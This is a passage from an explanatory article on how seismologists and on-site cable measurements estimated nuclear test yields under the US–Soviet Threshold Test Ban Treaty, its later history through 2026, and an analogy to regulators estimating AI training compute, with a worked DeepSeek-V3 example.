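Kearsarge was an easy test for seismology, however. Soviet analysts had received the yields of five earlier Nevada explosions in June, and the Americans had known the yields of their own tests for decades. TASS wrote that the yield was 140 kt "as planned", so the Soviet side had learned the planned figure by the time it published its own. An exact match is less impressive if the analysts knew that figure before they made their estimate. The dispute was about converting magnitudes from Kazakhstan into yields, so no explosion in Nevada could settle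 it.

### The explosion in Kazakhstan

The second device exploded at 8 a.m. Moscow time on 14 September, 642 metres underground at Shagan River. Soviet press reports put the satellite hole 10 to 15 metres from the main one. At 15 metres, the shock wave would have taken about a millisecond to reach the cable, and the analysts would have lost the earliest part of the interval they wanted. The recorders were in trailers a kilometre away. Observers stood four kilometres from the explosion, where Pravda's correspondent felt a blow against his heels. He compared it to standing on a table while a strong friend hit it from below with a sledgehammer.

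TASS announced only that the yield was between 100 and 150 kt, a range already stated in the agreement. The White House said in a statement that day that the two experiments had "demonstrated the effectiveness and nonintrusiveness of CORRTEX" (Reagan Library, 1988). Palenykh told Izvestia that the Geneva delegations would not begin examining the results in detail for another month.

On 30 October the New York Times published yields for the Kazakh explosion. Sykes gives them as 115 kt from the American on-site measurement and 122 kt from the Soviet one. The following spring Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) combined P waves and surface waves to calculate a yield of 113 kt in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*. They had already seen the on-site figures, but they used calibration curves from earlier work, which limited their freedom to adjust the result.

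A third kind of wave, Lg, gave a consistent yield. In *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990) described records from four stations within 750 km of the explosion, a range at which the US government had chosen not to record. The average Lg magnitude was 5.97, which they converted to 118 kt using a formula from Nevada, with no correction for the mantle. The estimate depends on the formula, since the Nevada formula that the Office of Technology Assessment published gives about 139 kt for the same magnitude.

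The reported yields, in kilotons, were as follows:

| Measurement | Nevada, 17 August | Kazakhstan, 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| American, on site | 155 and 163 | 115 |
| Soviet, on site | – | 122 |
| Distant seismic stations | 140 | 113 |
| Seismic stations within 750 km | – | 118 |

### What one known yield could settle

The seismic estimate of 113 kt was 2 percent below the American on-site figure and 7 percent below the Soviet one. The two on-site figures differed by 6 percent. For this explosion, at least, seismologists working from a distance estimated the yield about as well as teams with cables next to the device.

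Part of that was luck, since even a method with a factor of uncertainty of 1.5 will land within 7 percent of the true yield about one time in four. Sykes and Ekstrom got a less exact result when they used surface waves alone, from which Sykes reports a maximum of 145 kt. Two explosions are too few to establish the accuracy of either method, and nobody has published an independent yield for either explosion. The results are compatible with the Office of Technology Assessment's conclusion in May 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology, and they contradict the administration's suggestion that seismic estimates were too poor to use.

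The Kazakh explosion was more informative about the charge of cheating. Seismologists at Columbia had estimated the largest Soviet tests at about 150 kt. If those tests had actually reached 300 kt, the seismologists' method must have given half the true yield at Shagan River. It should then have put the September explosion at around 60 kt, but the cable measurements gave 115 to 122 kt. That discrepancy is far too large for random errors in the two methods to plausibly hide.

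The explosion was less decisive about the exact size of the magnitude bias. The Columbia group had used a correction of 0.35. If the P waves matched the on-site yield of 118 kt with that correction, the government's 1977 correction of 0.2 would have given about 180 kt, an apparent violation by a test that both countries had measured as within the limit. But a single explosion may have unusually strong or weak P waves. If their random error was the same as in Nevada, it was about 0.13 magnitude units in either direction, and the on-site yield was itself uncertain by a factor of 1.3. Together these errors come to about 0.16 units, slightly more than the difference between the two corrections. The explosion alone therefore made 0.2 look unlikely but didn't quite rule it out. The case for a larger correction was strong because the explosion agreed with earlier evidence from absorption, Rayleigh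 waves and Lg waves.

An explosion of known yield can also be used to estimate the yields of earlier tests in the same ground from their seismic records. By Sykes's formula, a 150 kt test in the same part of Shagan River should have a P-wave magnitude only 0.08 higher than a 118 kt test, while a 300 kt test should be 0.32 higher. A test at twice the limit would therefore stand out, but one at 160 or 170 kt would not, because an error of a few hundredths of a magnitude unit could account for its difference from a 150 kt test.

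The comparison becomes less reliable elsewhere on the site. P waves differ in strength between the two ends of Shagan River, so applying a calibration from one end to the other would introduce an error of a factor of about 1.5. Lg waves can help transfer the calibration, but Sykes preferred not to rely on a single event. The September explosion did not calibrate Novaya Zemlya, but Sykes thought that one or a few CORRTEX measurements there would allow seismologists to recalculate the yields of past explosions at that site too.

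A single explosion near 120 kt also could not show how magnitude changes with yield. That requires explosions of several sizes with known yields, and the five yields from the June exchange were all from large tests. This hardly mattered for judging compliance near 150 kt, but it mattered for any future treaty with a much lower limit. CORRTEX could not provide the missing yields for small tests, because the usual analysis of a 10 kt explosion would need a satellite hole within about 4 metres of the device.

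### Trust among scientists, secrecy about the figures

Many participants remembered the experiment more for the people they met than for its measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, considered the experiment's main result to be "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists", according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of one of the two Soviet weapons laboratories, recalled an American at Semipalatinsk who said he had pictured Soviet people quite differently and could no longer imagine how the two countries might start a war.

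The people who gave these accounts had reason to be proud of their work, but events partly support what they remember. The same laboratories later worked out verification procedures together in Geneva, and American and Russian participants later traced their scientific cooperation to the experiment. Lieutenant General Arkadiy Ilyenko, who commanded the Soviet test site, told Soviet television that engineers and scientists could have reached an agreement much sooner if it had been up to them.

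The public was not given the results. On 26 October 1988, four days before the New York Times printed its figures, a British minister told Parliament only that each side was analysing the results (Hansard, *Nuclear Test*). In December 1991 Sykes still called it unfortunate that the yields of both explosions, and of the five earlier tests at each site, remained classified. He had to check his work against numbers from a newspaper.

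Both governments already had these figures, so neither was keeping them secret from the other. The Soviet Union also appears to have been willing to publish them. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council stated under oath that Viktor Karpov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, told him in July 1989 that the Soviets had proposed releasing the data and the Americans had refused. Robinson declared that the negotiators had never agreed on a release. Van der Vink and Paine point out that this left open the possibility that the United States had prevented one.

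The council and a lawyers' group sued the Department of Energy for the data under the Freedom of Information Act. The department argued that the evidence of Soviet consent was hearsay, and that it could not reveal what it knew about the Soviet position because it had learned this in confidential talks. The judge found that if Moscow had already said it was willing to release the yields, the United States had nothing left to negotiate. The court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved.

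## Soviet yields disclosed from 1989 and the recalculated record

While the US government was withholding the yields it had received from Moscow, Soviet scientists began to publish others. *Characteristics of 96 underground nuclear explosions at the Semipalatinsk proving ground* (Bocharov, Zelentsov and Mikhailov, 1989) described tests from 1961 to 1972 and gave yields for some of them. Viktor Mikhailov had led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada a year earlier. Three of the published yields were for large explosions at Shagan River: 125 kt on 30 November 1969, 165 kt on 2 November 1972 and 140 kt on 10 December 1972. A fourth explosion there, in February 1972, yielded 16 kt.

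These tests predated the limit, which took effect in 1976, but they were useful for calibration. Western stations had recorded them, so seismologists could now compare the signals with the published yields. Van der Vink and Paine plotted four of the yields against Lg magnitudes from Norway, and all four agreed to within the factor of 1.3 claimed for CORRTEX. They could not plot the five other yields that the Soviet government had handed over privately in June 1988, or the yield of the joint explosion in Kazakhstan, because these were still secret.

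### Why the published yields needed a check

The Soviet government had been accused of cheating and had chosen which yields to release, so it could have misled foreign analysts by understating them. If the explosion announced at 165 kt had really yielded 250 kt, analysts who trusted the announcement would have estimated a later 225 kt test at about 150 kt, and a series of violations would have looked legal.

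Accurate figures could also mislead if the Soviet authors had picked explosions with unusually strong signals for their size. A formula fitted to those explosions would underestimate the yields of ordinary ones. The five private yields had the same weaknesses, because the United States had not measured any of those explosions on site either.

Sykes therefore built a magnitude-yield line that did not depend on the new figures. He first recalculated the P-wave magnitudes of the Soviet tests, using up to 100 stations for the larger ones. His station corrections kept the average from shifting when readings were missing, as they were from many Canadian and French stations for certain tests.

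He then fitted a line to thirteen explosions of announced yield in several countries, all of them in hard rock or below the water table, after adjusting their magnitudes to the south-western part of Shagan River. For Nevada he used the bias of 0.351 that Der and colleagues had published in 1985, four years before the Soviet disclosure. The line was

mb = 4.463 + 0.804 log Y

Adding the four Shagan River yields that Bocharov and colleagues had published gave the formula he used for his estimates:

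mb = 4.483 + 0.787 log Y

A magnitude that corresponds to 143 kt on the first line corresponds to 150 kt on the second, so the Soviet data slightly raised the estimated yields of later tests. If the Soviet Union had understated the yields it disclosed, the data would have lowered those estimates.

Two of the thirteen explosions, of 1.1 and 25 kt, were Soviet ones in salt at Azgir, north of the Caspian Sea. Moscow had announced those yields many years before, in an exchange on peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, and they hardly affected the line between 100 and 150 kt. A more serious limitation is that Sykes's check relied on the bias correction, which was itself in dispute. If the true bias had been much smaller than 0.351, his line would have been wrong, and the Soviet yields could have agreed with it only if they were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

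The explosion of September 1988 makes such a coincidence unlikely, because American scientists had measured its yield with their own cables. Sykes averaged the two reported on-site figures to get 119 kt and fitted this yield together with the three large Soviet yields. When he averaged the P-wave and Lg magnitudes, the four explosions lay along a single line with a standard deviation of 0.018 magnitude units, or about 5 percent in yield. If the three older tests had been 30 percent larger than announced, the 1988 explosion would have fallen about 0.09 units off the line through them. Even with only four explosions, a large falsification would have been hard to miss.

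### Three areas at one test site

To correct for the weaker P waves from the north-eastern part of Shagan River, Sykes mapped the difference between each explosion's P-wave magnitude and its Lg magnitude, which he used as the standard. The difference changed steadily from south-west to north-east. He divided the site into three zones with two straight boundaries, roughly parallel to its geological structures, and placed them so that as few explosions as possible fell on the wrong side. He left P-wave magnitudes unchanged in the south-west, and added 0.067 in the middle zone and 0.145 in the north-east.

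Lg and P waves alone could not show which of the two varied across the site. The yields published in 1989 helped resolve this because the three largest explosions were in three different areas. The magnitudes in the table are from Ringdal (1989), *NORSAR P-wave detection and yield estimation of selected Semipalatinsk explosions*, and the fifth column adds Sykes's corrections.

| Test | Area | Published yield | P-wave mb | Corrected mb | Lg magnitude |
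|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 1969 | Middle | 125 kt | 6.02 | 6.09 | 6.04 |
| 10 December 1972 | North-east | 140 kt | 5.96 | 6.11 | 6.10 |
| 2 November 1972 | South-west | 165 kt | 6.16 | 6.16 | 6.12 |

Before correction, the 140 kt explosion has a smaller P-wave magnitude than the 125 kt one. The correction puts all three explosions in order of yield, and the Lg magnitudes are in that order without a correction for location. The Lg value for December 1972 allows for a smaller explosion at another part of Semipalatinsk a few seconds earlier, whose waves had mixed with those from Shagan River. Sykes found that he could not get consistent yields by assuming that P waves were uniform and Lg waves varied.

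Ringdal reached much the same conclusion by comparing the two 1972 explosions directly. After allowing for their published yields, he found that the P waves from the north-eastern one were 0.13 magnitude units weaker. Before the yields were public, he and Marshall had used Lg waves to estimate a difference of 0.15. The agreement supports both the ratio between the two Soviet yields and the division of the site, though it would not reveal an error that changed both yields by the same factor.

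### The tests from 1976 to 1988

Sykes used the corrected P waves and the Lg waves together to recalculate the yields of the Shagan River tests from the start of the limit to mid-1988. Only five had central values above 150 kt: 157, 158, 162, 169 and 170 kt. The highest was 13 percent over the limit, and he could not say with high confidence that any of the five had exceeded it. For two of them he had only P waves. More often, one kind of wave gave a yield above 150 kt and the other gave a yield below it, with an average somewhat under the limit.

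The explosion of 23 July 1973 is an example of a yield clearly above 150 kt, although it took place nearly three years before the limit applied. Sykes estimated it at 193 kt, with an uncertainty factor of 1.22 from the disagreement between P and Lg waves, giving a range of 158 to 235 kt. He also allowed for an error of a factor of 1.2 in the formula itself, which lowers the bottom of the range to about 147 kt but still leaves about a 97 percent chance that the yield exceeded 150 kt. He thought seismologists could recognise any past or future test above about 190 kt as significantly larger than the limit.

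The method could not establish or rule out an excess of 10 percent or less. For example, the test of 2 November 1972 had an announced yield of 165 kt, 10 percent above the later limit, but Sykes calculated 144 kt from P waves and 165 kt from Lg waves, an average of 154 kt. If the same explosion had taken place in 1977, his estimate would have given no good reason to suspect a violation. He named 18 August 1979 (169 kt) and 27 October 1984 (170 kt) as the most likely dates of a small breach.

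In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment printed a Columbia estimate of 140 kt for the October 1984 explosion. Sykes's new estimate was 21 percent higher. Because two calculations from the same university differed by that much, an individual yield should not be read to the nearest few kilotons.

Ringdal and Marshall's *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions* (1989) offers a second set of estimates. Sykes found that his yields agreed with theirs to within about 15 percent. Ringdal and Marshall made their calculations before the Soviet publication, so their estimates can be tested against yields they did not know. They estimated 135, 162 and 167 kt for the three large explosions, compared with published figures of 125, 140 and 165 kt. They estimated 115 kt for the explosion of September 1988, but they had seen its reported yield before publishing. On average, their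 estimates for these four explosions are about 5 percent too high.

The table lists every test since 1976 whose combined P-wave and Lg yield estimate is above 150 kt. The last column shows each estimate lowered by 5 percent to better fit the four known yields.

| Test | Ringdal and Marshall | Lowered by 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 1979 | 154 kt | 146 kt |
| 18 August 1979 | 174 kt | 165 kt |
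| 14 September 1980 (P waves only) | 189 kt | 180 kt |
| 13 September 1981 | 162 kt | 154 kt |
| 27 December 1981 | 156 kt | 148 kt |
| 26 May 1984 | 157 kt | 149 kt |
| 27 October 1984 | 163 kt | 155 kt |

Both studies put a handful of tests slightly above the limit, including those of August 1979 and October 1984. Their results differ most for the September 1980 test, which had troubled Carter's officials. Sykes's highest estimates are for the other two tests, so he must have put September 1980 at 162 kt or less.

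The higher figure for that test depends on P waves alone. In Ringdal and Marshall's data, P-wave and Lg magnitudes from the same area typically differed by about 0.04, which makes a yield estimate uncertain by a factor of roughly 1.2, so an estimate of 180 kt has a range of about 147 to 221 kt. The 180 kt estimate is also the highest of nearly eighty since 1976, so random error has probably raised it. The test may well have been legal, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the other tests.

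### Later Soviet and Russian figures

At a meeting in Norway in September 1991, Mikhailov presented a bar chart of yields for 42 tests at Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic site that the 1988 experiment had not calibrated. Fisk, Gray and McCartor (1992), in *Multivariate Seismic Calibration for the Novaya Zemlya Test Site*, measured the bars against a 150 kt mark at the edge of the chart. By their measurement, the largest yield shown for a test after March 1976 was 144 kt, in September 1979.

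The chart is poor evidence on its own. It included a test in July 1972 that Russian scientists later said had never taken place, and it listed two explosions of October 1975 at about 10 kt each when they had been around a megaton. The Russian scientists who confirmed these mistakes also questioned the accuracy of the rest. But the chart's figures for tests made under the limit are mostly higher than the estimates foreign seismologists had published, so it does not look like an attempt to understate those tests. For the 144 kt test, two earlier estimates had been 81 and 55 kt.

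The two bars for 11 October 1980 represent explosions of 139 and 30 kt, which together would exceed the 150-kt limit. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, the United States and Russia count several explosions as one test, and add their yields, only if they occur within a circle 2 km across and within a tenth of a second. The October 1980 explosions were about 7 km apart, so they counted as two legal tests.

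In 1996 the Russian ministries of atomic energy and defence published an official list of all 715 Soviet tests. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program*, a digest of the list by seismologists at Columbia, records exact yields for only 27 of the 340 underground tests at Semipalatinsk. For the others, the list gives a broad range. The list repeats the large yields published in 1989, but it does not independently confirm them because Mikhailov was its chief editor.

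One figure in the list seems at first to revive the charge of cheating. The crater explosion of January 1965, on which Ringdal and Marshall had based all their yields, appears there at 140 kt instead of 111 kt. By their method, every other yield should then rise by the same 26 percent, taking the test of 18 August 1979 to about 219 kt and that of October 1984 to about 206 kt. The explosions of known yield show why this would be a mistake:

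| Test | Known yield | Ringdal and Marshall's estimate | Estimate raised by 26 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 1969 | 125 kt | 135 kt | 170 kt |
| 2 November 1972 | 165 kt | 167 kt | 211 kt |
| 10 December 1972 | 140 kt | 162 kt | 204 kt |
| 14 September 1988 | 115–122 kt | 115 kt | 145 kt |

The higher calibration makes every estimate less accurate, including the one for the explosion that American scientists measured on site. If the official 140 kt is right, the simplest explanation is that the crater explosion sent out weaker seismic waves than Ringdal and Marshall had allowed for. They would then have underestimated both its yield and the signal that a fully buried explosion of that yield would produce, and the two errors largely cancelled.

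The list also gives the total yield of each year's underground tests at Semipalatinsk, which allows a rough check on the whole record. The totals for 1976 to 1988 add up to 7,600 kt. Ringdal and Marshall's estimates for Shagan River in those years come to about 7,240 kt, leaving out an event of September 1984 that proved to be a chemical explosion. Lowering them by 5 percent gives 6,880 kt. That leaves about 720 kt for the remaining 100 or so tests at Semipalatinsk, or about 7 kt each, which is plausible because most of them were small. If the Shagan River tests had been twice as large, they alone would have released nearly 14,000 kt.

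The 1980 total of 600 kt for 18 tests also bears on the doubtful test of that September. Ringdal and Marshall's estimates for the six other Shagan River tests that year total about 430 kt after the same reduction, leaving at most about 170 kt for the September test and eleven tests elsewhere on the site. This favours Sykes's lower figure. But a government that wanted to conceal a breach could have reduced the annual total as well, and errors in the other six estimates might account for part of the difference.

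These later figures do not change Sykes's 1991 result. They are consistent with Soviet testing up to the limit and do not support the yields of 300 kt or more that American officials had once suspected. They cannot show whether the tests of August 1979, September 1980 and October 1984 slightly exceeded 150 kt, because the official list gives no exact yield for any weapons test at Semipalatinsk after 1972.

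## The 1990 verification rules and the standing of the limit today

On 1 June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a new verification protocol to the treaty in Washington. It gave each country the right to measure the other's larger tests at the test site, whereas the 1974 protocol had relied on an exchange of data. The Soviet Union conducted its last test before the new rights took effect, so American teams never used them there.

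### What the protocol allows

The rights in the protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* depend on the planned yield that the testing country declares:

| Planned yield | What the other country may do |
|---|---|
| 35 kt or less | Usually nothing on site |
| Over 35 and up to 50 kt | Inspect the site |
| Over 50 kt | Measure the shock wave, use seismic stations in the testing country, or both; inspect the site only if it does not measure the shock wave |

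An inspection team checks what the host has reported about the rock, the holes and any cavities near the device. It does not measure the yield, but knowing the rock helps analysts interpret seismic signals recorded elsewhere.

The protocol makes an exception for countries that conduct few large tests. For the first five calendar years, each country could measure the shock wave of at least two of the other's tests a year, even if all of them were planned at 50 kt or less. From the sixth year, the minimum is one. According to the protocol, one purpose of this right is to improve each country's own monitoring. In practice, the right gives each country explosions of known yield for calibration.

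Each June the two governments tell each other how many tests above 35 kt and above 50 kt they plan for the following year. At least 200 days before a test that the other country may monitor, the testing country gives the planned date, the rock type, the depth of the hole and a location accurate to about a kilometre. It must also state whether the planned yield exceeds 35 or 50 kt, but need not give the yield itself. The other country then has 20 days to choose its monitoring methods. It can revise that choice only if the testing country moves the test or raises the planned yield above 50 kt.

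A host that declared a 150 kt test as 50 kt to avoid a shock-wave measurement would need foreign seismologists to underestimate the yield by a factor of three. Even if their estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, that would happen only about once in 1,300 tests. The on-site rights therefore depend on distant seismic stations to check the declared yields.

For a shock-wave measurement in a vertical hole, the host drills the satellite hole about 11 metres from the main one. The visitors may survey both holes, collect rock from up to ten depths and watch the host fill the holes. A standard canister can be at most 12 metres long and 3 metres wide, which limits the distortion that a long canister causes. The visitors may measure the canister and inspect its exterior, then watch the host lower it into the ground.

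Other rules protect the host's secrets. No more than 35 visitors may work on a standard test in a single hole at one time, and only the host's staff may take photographs. A device in each cable blocks signals unrelated to the yield measurement, and the host controls this device once everyone has left the area. After the explosion the visitors make two identical copies of the recordings, and the host chooses one and leaves the other with the visitors. If the visitors' equipment fails through no fault of the host, the test can go ahead without it.

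If a test above 50 kt does not fit the standard arrangement, the visiting country can demand a reference test, a standard explosion of more than 50 kt at a similar depth and between 300 metres and 2 km away. It can measure the shock wave of the reference test and compare the seismic signals of the two explosions, the calibration that the Office of Technology Assessment had recommended. The negotiators thus turned to seismology for the tests where a shock-wave measurement was likely to be least reliable.

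### Ratification and the end of testing

The Senate voted unanimously for ratification on 25 September 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. According to van der Vink and Paine, Senate leaders had agreed beforehand that nobody would offer amendments. The resolution endorsed both continued testing and negotiations towards a complete ban. The Bush administration told the Senate that it would not consider further limits until the new rules had been in use for some time, but did not say how long. By then the two countries had conducted about 500 explosions since the limit took effect in 1976.

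The on-site rights applied only to tests at least 200 days after entry into force, so they began on 29 June 1991. By then the Soviet Union had already conducted its last test, at Novaya Zemlya on 24 October 1990. Testing in Kazakhstan had stopped a year before that, after two explosions leaked radioactive material in February 1989 and a popular movement demanded that the site be closed. Mikhail Gorbachev declared a one-year moratorium in October 1991, and Boris Yeltsin continued it for Russia. The United States kept testing in Nevada until September 1992, so Soviet and then Russian teams had about fifteen months in which they could have monitored a large American test.

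### Was on-site measurement necessary?

The Reagan and Bush administrations argued that seismology could not verify the limit effectively without on-site measurements. They had a good point about calibration, since American officials could not check the yields that Moscow supplied. The seismic monitoring that the Office of Technology Assessment preferred would therefore also have needed a few yields measured on site or explosions of American devices. The practical disagreement was over whether to measure every large test with cables or to calibrate with a few shots and then rely on seismic stations.

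The administrations' claim that CORRTEX was more accurate is less convincing. In the 1988 experiment, seismic estimates made from a distance had already agreed closely with cable measurements. Van der Vink and Paine add that the promised factor of 1.3 applied only to rock types in which the United States had experience, a condition officials often left out in public. The rules on canisters and the geological data needed for CORRTEX would also have improved seismic estimates. With those rules and data, there was little technical reason to send a team to every test above 50 kt at a calibrated site.

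On-site measurement may still have helped politically. In 1987 several senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields, and in 1990 none voted against the treaty. But the Cold War was also ending, so it is hard to separate the effect of the new protocol from that of better relations with Moscow.

Critics said that negotiating over CORRTEX, which cannot detect secret tests, diverted effort from a complete test ban, and Frank Gaffney's account confirms that some officials valued the delay. But the negotiations were probably not the main obstacle to a ban. Reagan had already declined to join the Soviet moratorium of 1985 to 1987. Both he and Bush opposed further limits, and they had several reasons besides CORRTEX to refuse a ban.

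Seismologists meanwhile collected data that would be needed for a complete ban. In April 1988 the consortium IRIS, the US Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy of Sciences began a joint programme. When van der Vink and Paine wrote in 1993, it had 11 stations operating in the former Soviet Union and seven more under construction. They also thought the acceptance of intrusive inspection would help in negotiating a global ban, so even these critics saw some value in the effort.

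### The treaty's standing in 2026

The treaty is still in force, as far as its text and the public record show. Article V renews it every five years unless either country gives notice of termination at least six months before the period ends. Neither government has announced giving such notice. If neither did, the treaty renewed for the seventh time on 11 December 2025 and runs until December 2030. Either country can also withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

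Russia took over the Soviet Union's treaty obligations after the Soviet Union dissolved. Russia and the United States amended the protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* in an exchange of notes in December 1992 and February 1993, and Russia registered the treaty with the United Nations that March. China was never a party to the treaty, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* describes as now binding the United States and Russia.

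A complete ban would make the limit redundant, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force. Nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it first had not done so by February 2026, according to the CTBTO (2026), which runs the ban's monitoring system. Major nuclear powers have instead observed voluntary moratoriums since the 1990s. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported in September that the American administration's approach had put these moratoriums in question.

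In autumn 2025 President Donald Trump told the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department tests nuclear weapons, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Russia had also threatened to resume testing. In February 2026 Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield. DiNanno's speech, in the US Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), named three other arms control treaties that had expired or that Trump had left, but did not mention the 150 kt limit.

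American tests as small as those DiNanno alleged would not breach the limit, but the protocol could still apply to them. As signed in 1990, it lets Russia measure the shock wave of one of the largest American tests each year, even if every test is planned at less than 50 kt. The United States would have to give 200 days' notice of that test. Russia would have to give the same notice if it resumed testing, so either country would find it difficult to respond suddenly to the other's test and still comply with the treaty.

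The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reported that the American experiment of 30 September 2026, which was not a nuclear test, used chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear explosions.

### Small signals and charges of secret testing

Recent accusations of secret testing involve a different measurement problem from the one in the 1980s. Seismologists could easily recognise a 150 kt explosion in Kazakhstan then, and the argument was about its yield. Under a complete ban, yield is irrelevant to compliance because even the smallest nuclear explosion would be a violation. A panel quoted by the CTBTO (2019) stressed that all signatories share this "zero-yield" understanding. The difficulty now is detecting a very weak signal and establishing that a nuclear explosion caused it.

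In August 1997, seismic stations recorded a small disturbance near Novaya Zemlya while Russia was active at the test site there, and some American officials suspected a nuclear test. Further analysis placed the disturbance beneath the Kara Sea, about 100 km or more from the site, and later that year the US government accepted that it had not been a nuclear explosion. The location settled most of the question without an accurate yield estimate.

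DiNanno was more specific in his speech of 6 February 2026. He said China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons". He accused China of hiding its tests by decoupling, or exploding a device in a large cavity so that less of its energy becomes seismic waves. He also said US compliance reports had found that Russia had conducted "supercritical" tests, in which a nuclear chain reaction briefly sustains itself. He gave no date or yield for any Russian test, so outsiders cannot check that charge against seismic records.

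DiNanno did not give a yield for the Chinese test of 22 June either. Zhou (2026), in *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations*, combined the two statements and reported that the June test was among those with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang, Kimball and Flatoff, in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, more accurately described it as a test "of an unspecified explosive yield". China denied the accusation and said the United States was inventing excuses to resume its own testing.

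On the day of the speech, the CTBTO stated that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that date. In a second statement on 17 February, it said its stations had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart at 9:18 UTC. Both were far below about 500 tonnes, the level at which the network can identify nuclear explosions, and the CTBTO concluded that it could not confidently determine their cause from its data alone. The second statement is more cautious than the first, and it neither confirms nor refutes the American charge.

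Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw was much more certain. He said there was "very little possibility" that the signal was anything but "a singular explosion", according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. He put its magnitude at 2.75 and its source at China's Lop Nur test site, about 450 miles from the station in Kazakhstan that recorded it. The two positions the CTBTO published are about 60 km apart, which is hard to reconcile with one explosion, but locations for such weak events may be inaccurate, and the United States may have other intelligence it has not released. PISM, a Polish research institute, noted in *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* on 17 February 2026 that no other government had confirmed the charge.

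The magnitude is a poor guide to the yield. Lynn Sykes's formula for Shagan River would give about 6 tonnes for an explosion of magnitude 2.75, but he fitted it to much larger explosions at a different site. If a cavity had reduced the seismic waves tenfold, the same formula would give about 120 tonnes. A mining blast of several tonnes and a muffled nuclear explosion many times larger could therefore produce signals of the same size.

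Small events are also common in the region. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June for signals resembling those of earlier events. The routine bulletin listed only one event in the area over those three days, of magnitude 3.87. Kitov's automatic search found 30, including 12 on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 6:00 and 15:00, which suggested mining and other industrial work. The disputed signal also came during those hours, though this doesn't identify its cause. No analyst had reviewed the 30 detections, but they show that a weak signal that day was not unusual in itself.

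Inspectors could look for better evidence on the ground, but the comprehensive ban allows inspections only once it enters into force, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. As with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty before 1990, delayed ratification is keeping both governments from using the measures most likely to settle the accusation.

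## Estimating AI training compute from outside

The European Union and several American states now decide which AI developers have special legal duties partly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Much like the American analysts who estimated Soviet yields, a regulator who doubts a developer's figure has to estimate a hidden quantity from incomplete evidence and judge whether it exceeds a legal threshold.

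A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers feed it text in small pieces called tokens and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. Nearly all the work is multiplication and addition, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The total is called training compute. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts, so legislators use it as a rough indicator of risk.

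### The legal thresholds

Under the current EU AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

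California's threshold is ten times higher, covering models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a nearly identical definition. Illinois closely follows both states and also requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

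An AI developer may exceed any of these thresholds, whether 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, as long as it accepts the duties that follow, whereas the 150 kt limit prohibited larger Soviet tests. A company competing to build the most capable model has good reason to go well past them. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months. Even a poor estimate is enough to show that a model far above a threshold has crossed it.

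### Two estimates for DeepSeek-V3

The first of the two usual methods starts from the model's design. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The second method starts from the hardware:

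C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100 percent, because chips spend some of their time waiting for data or for one another.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough in its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3 to try both. The model has 671 billion parameters but is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of them, 37 billion, for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

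C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU threshold. An analyst who knew only the total parameter count, 671 billion, and put it into the formula would get 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

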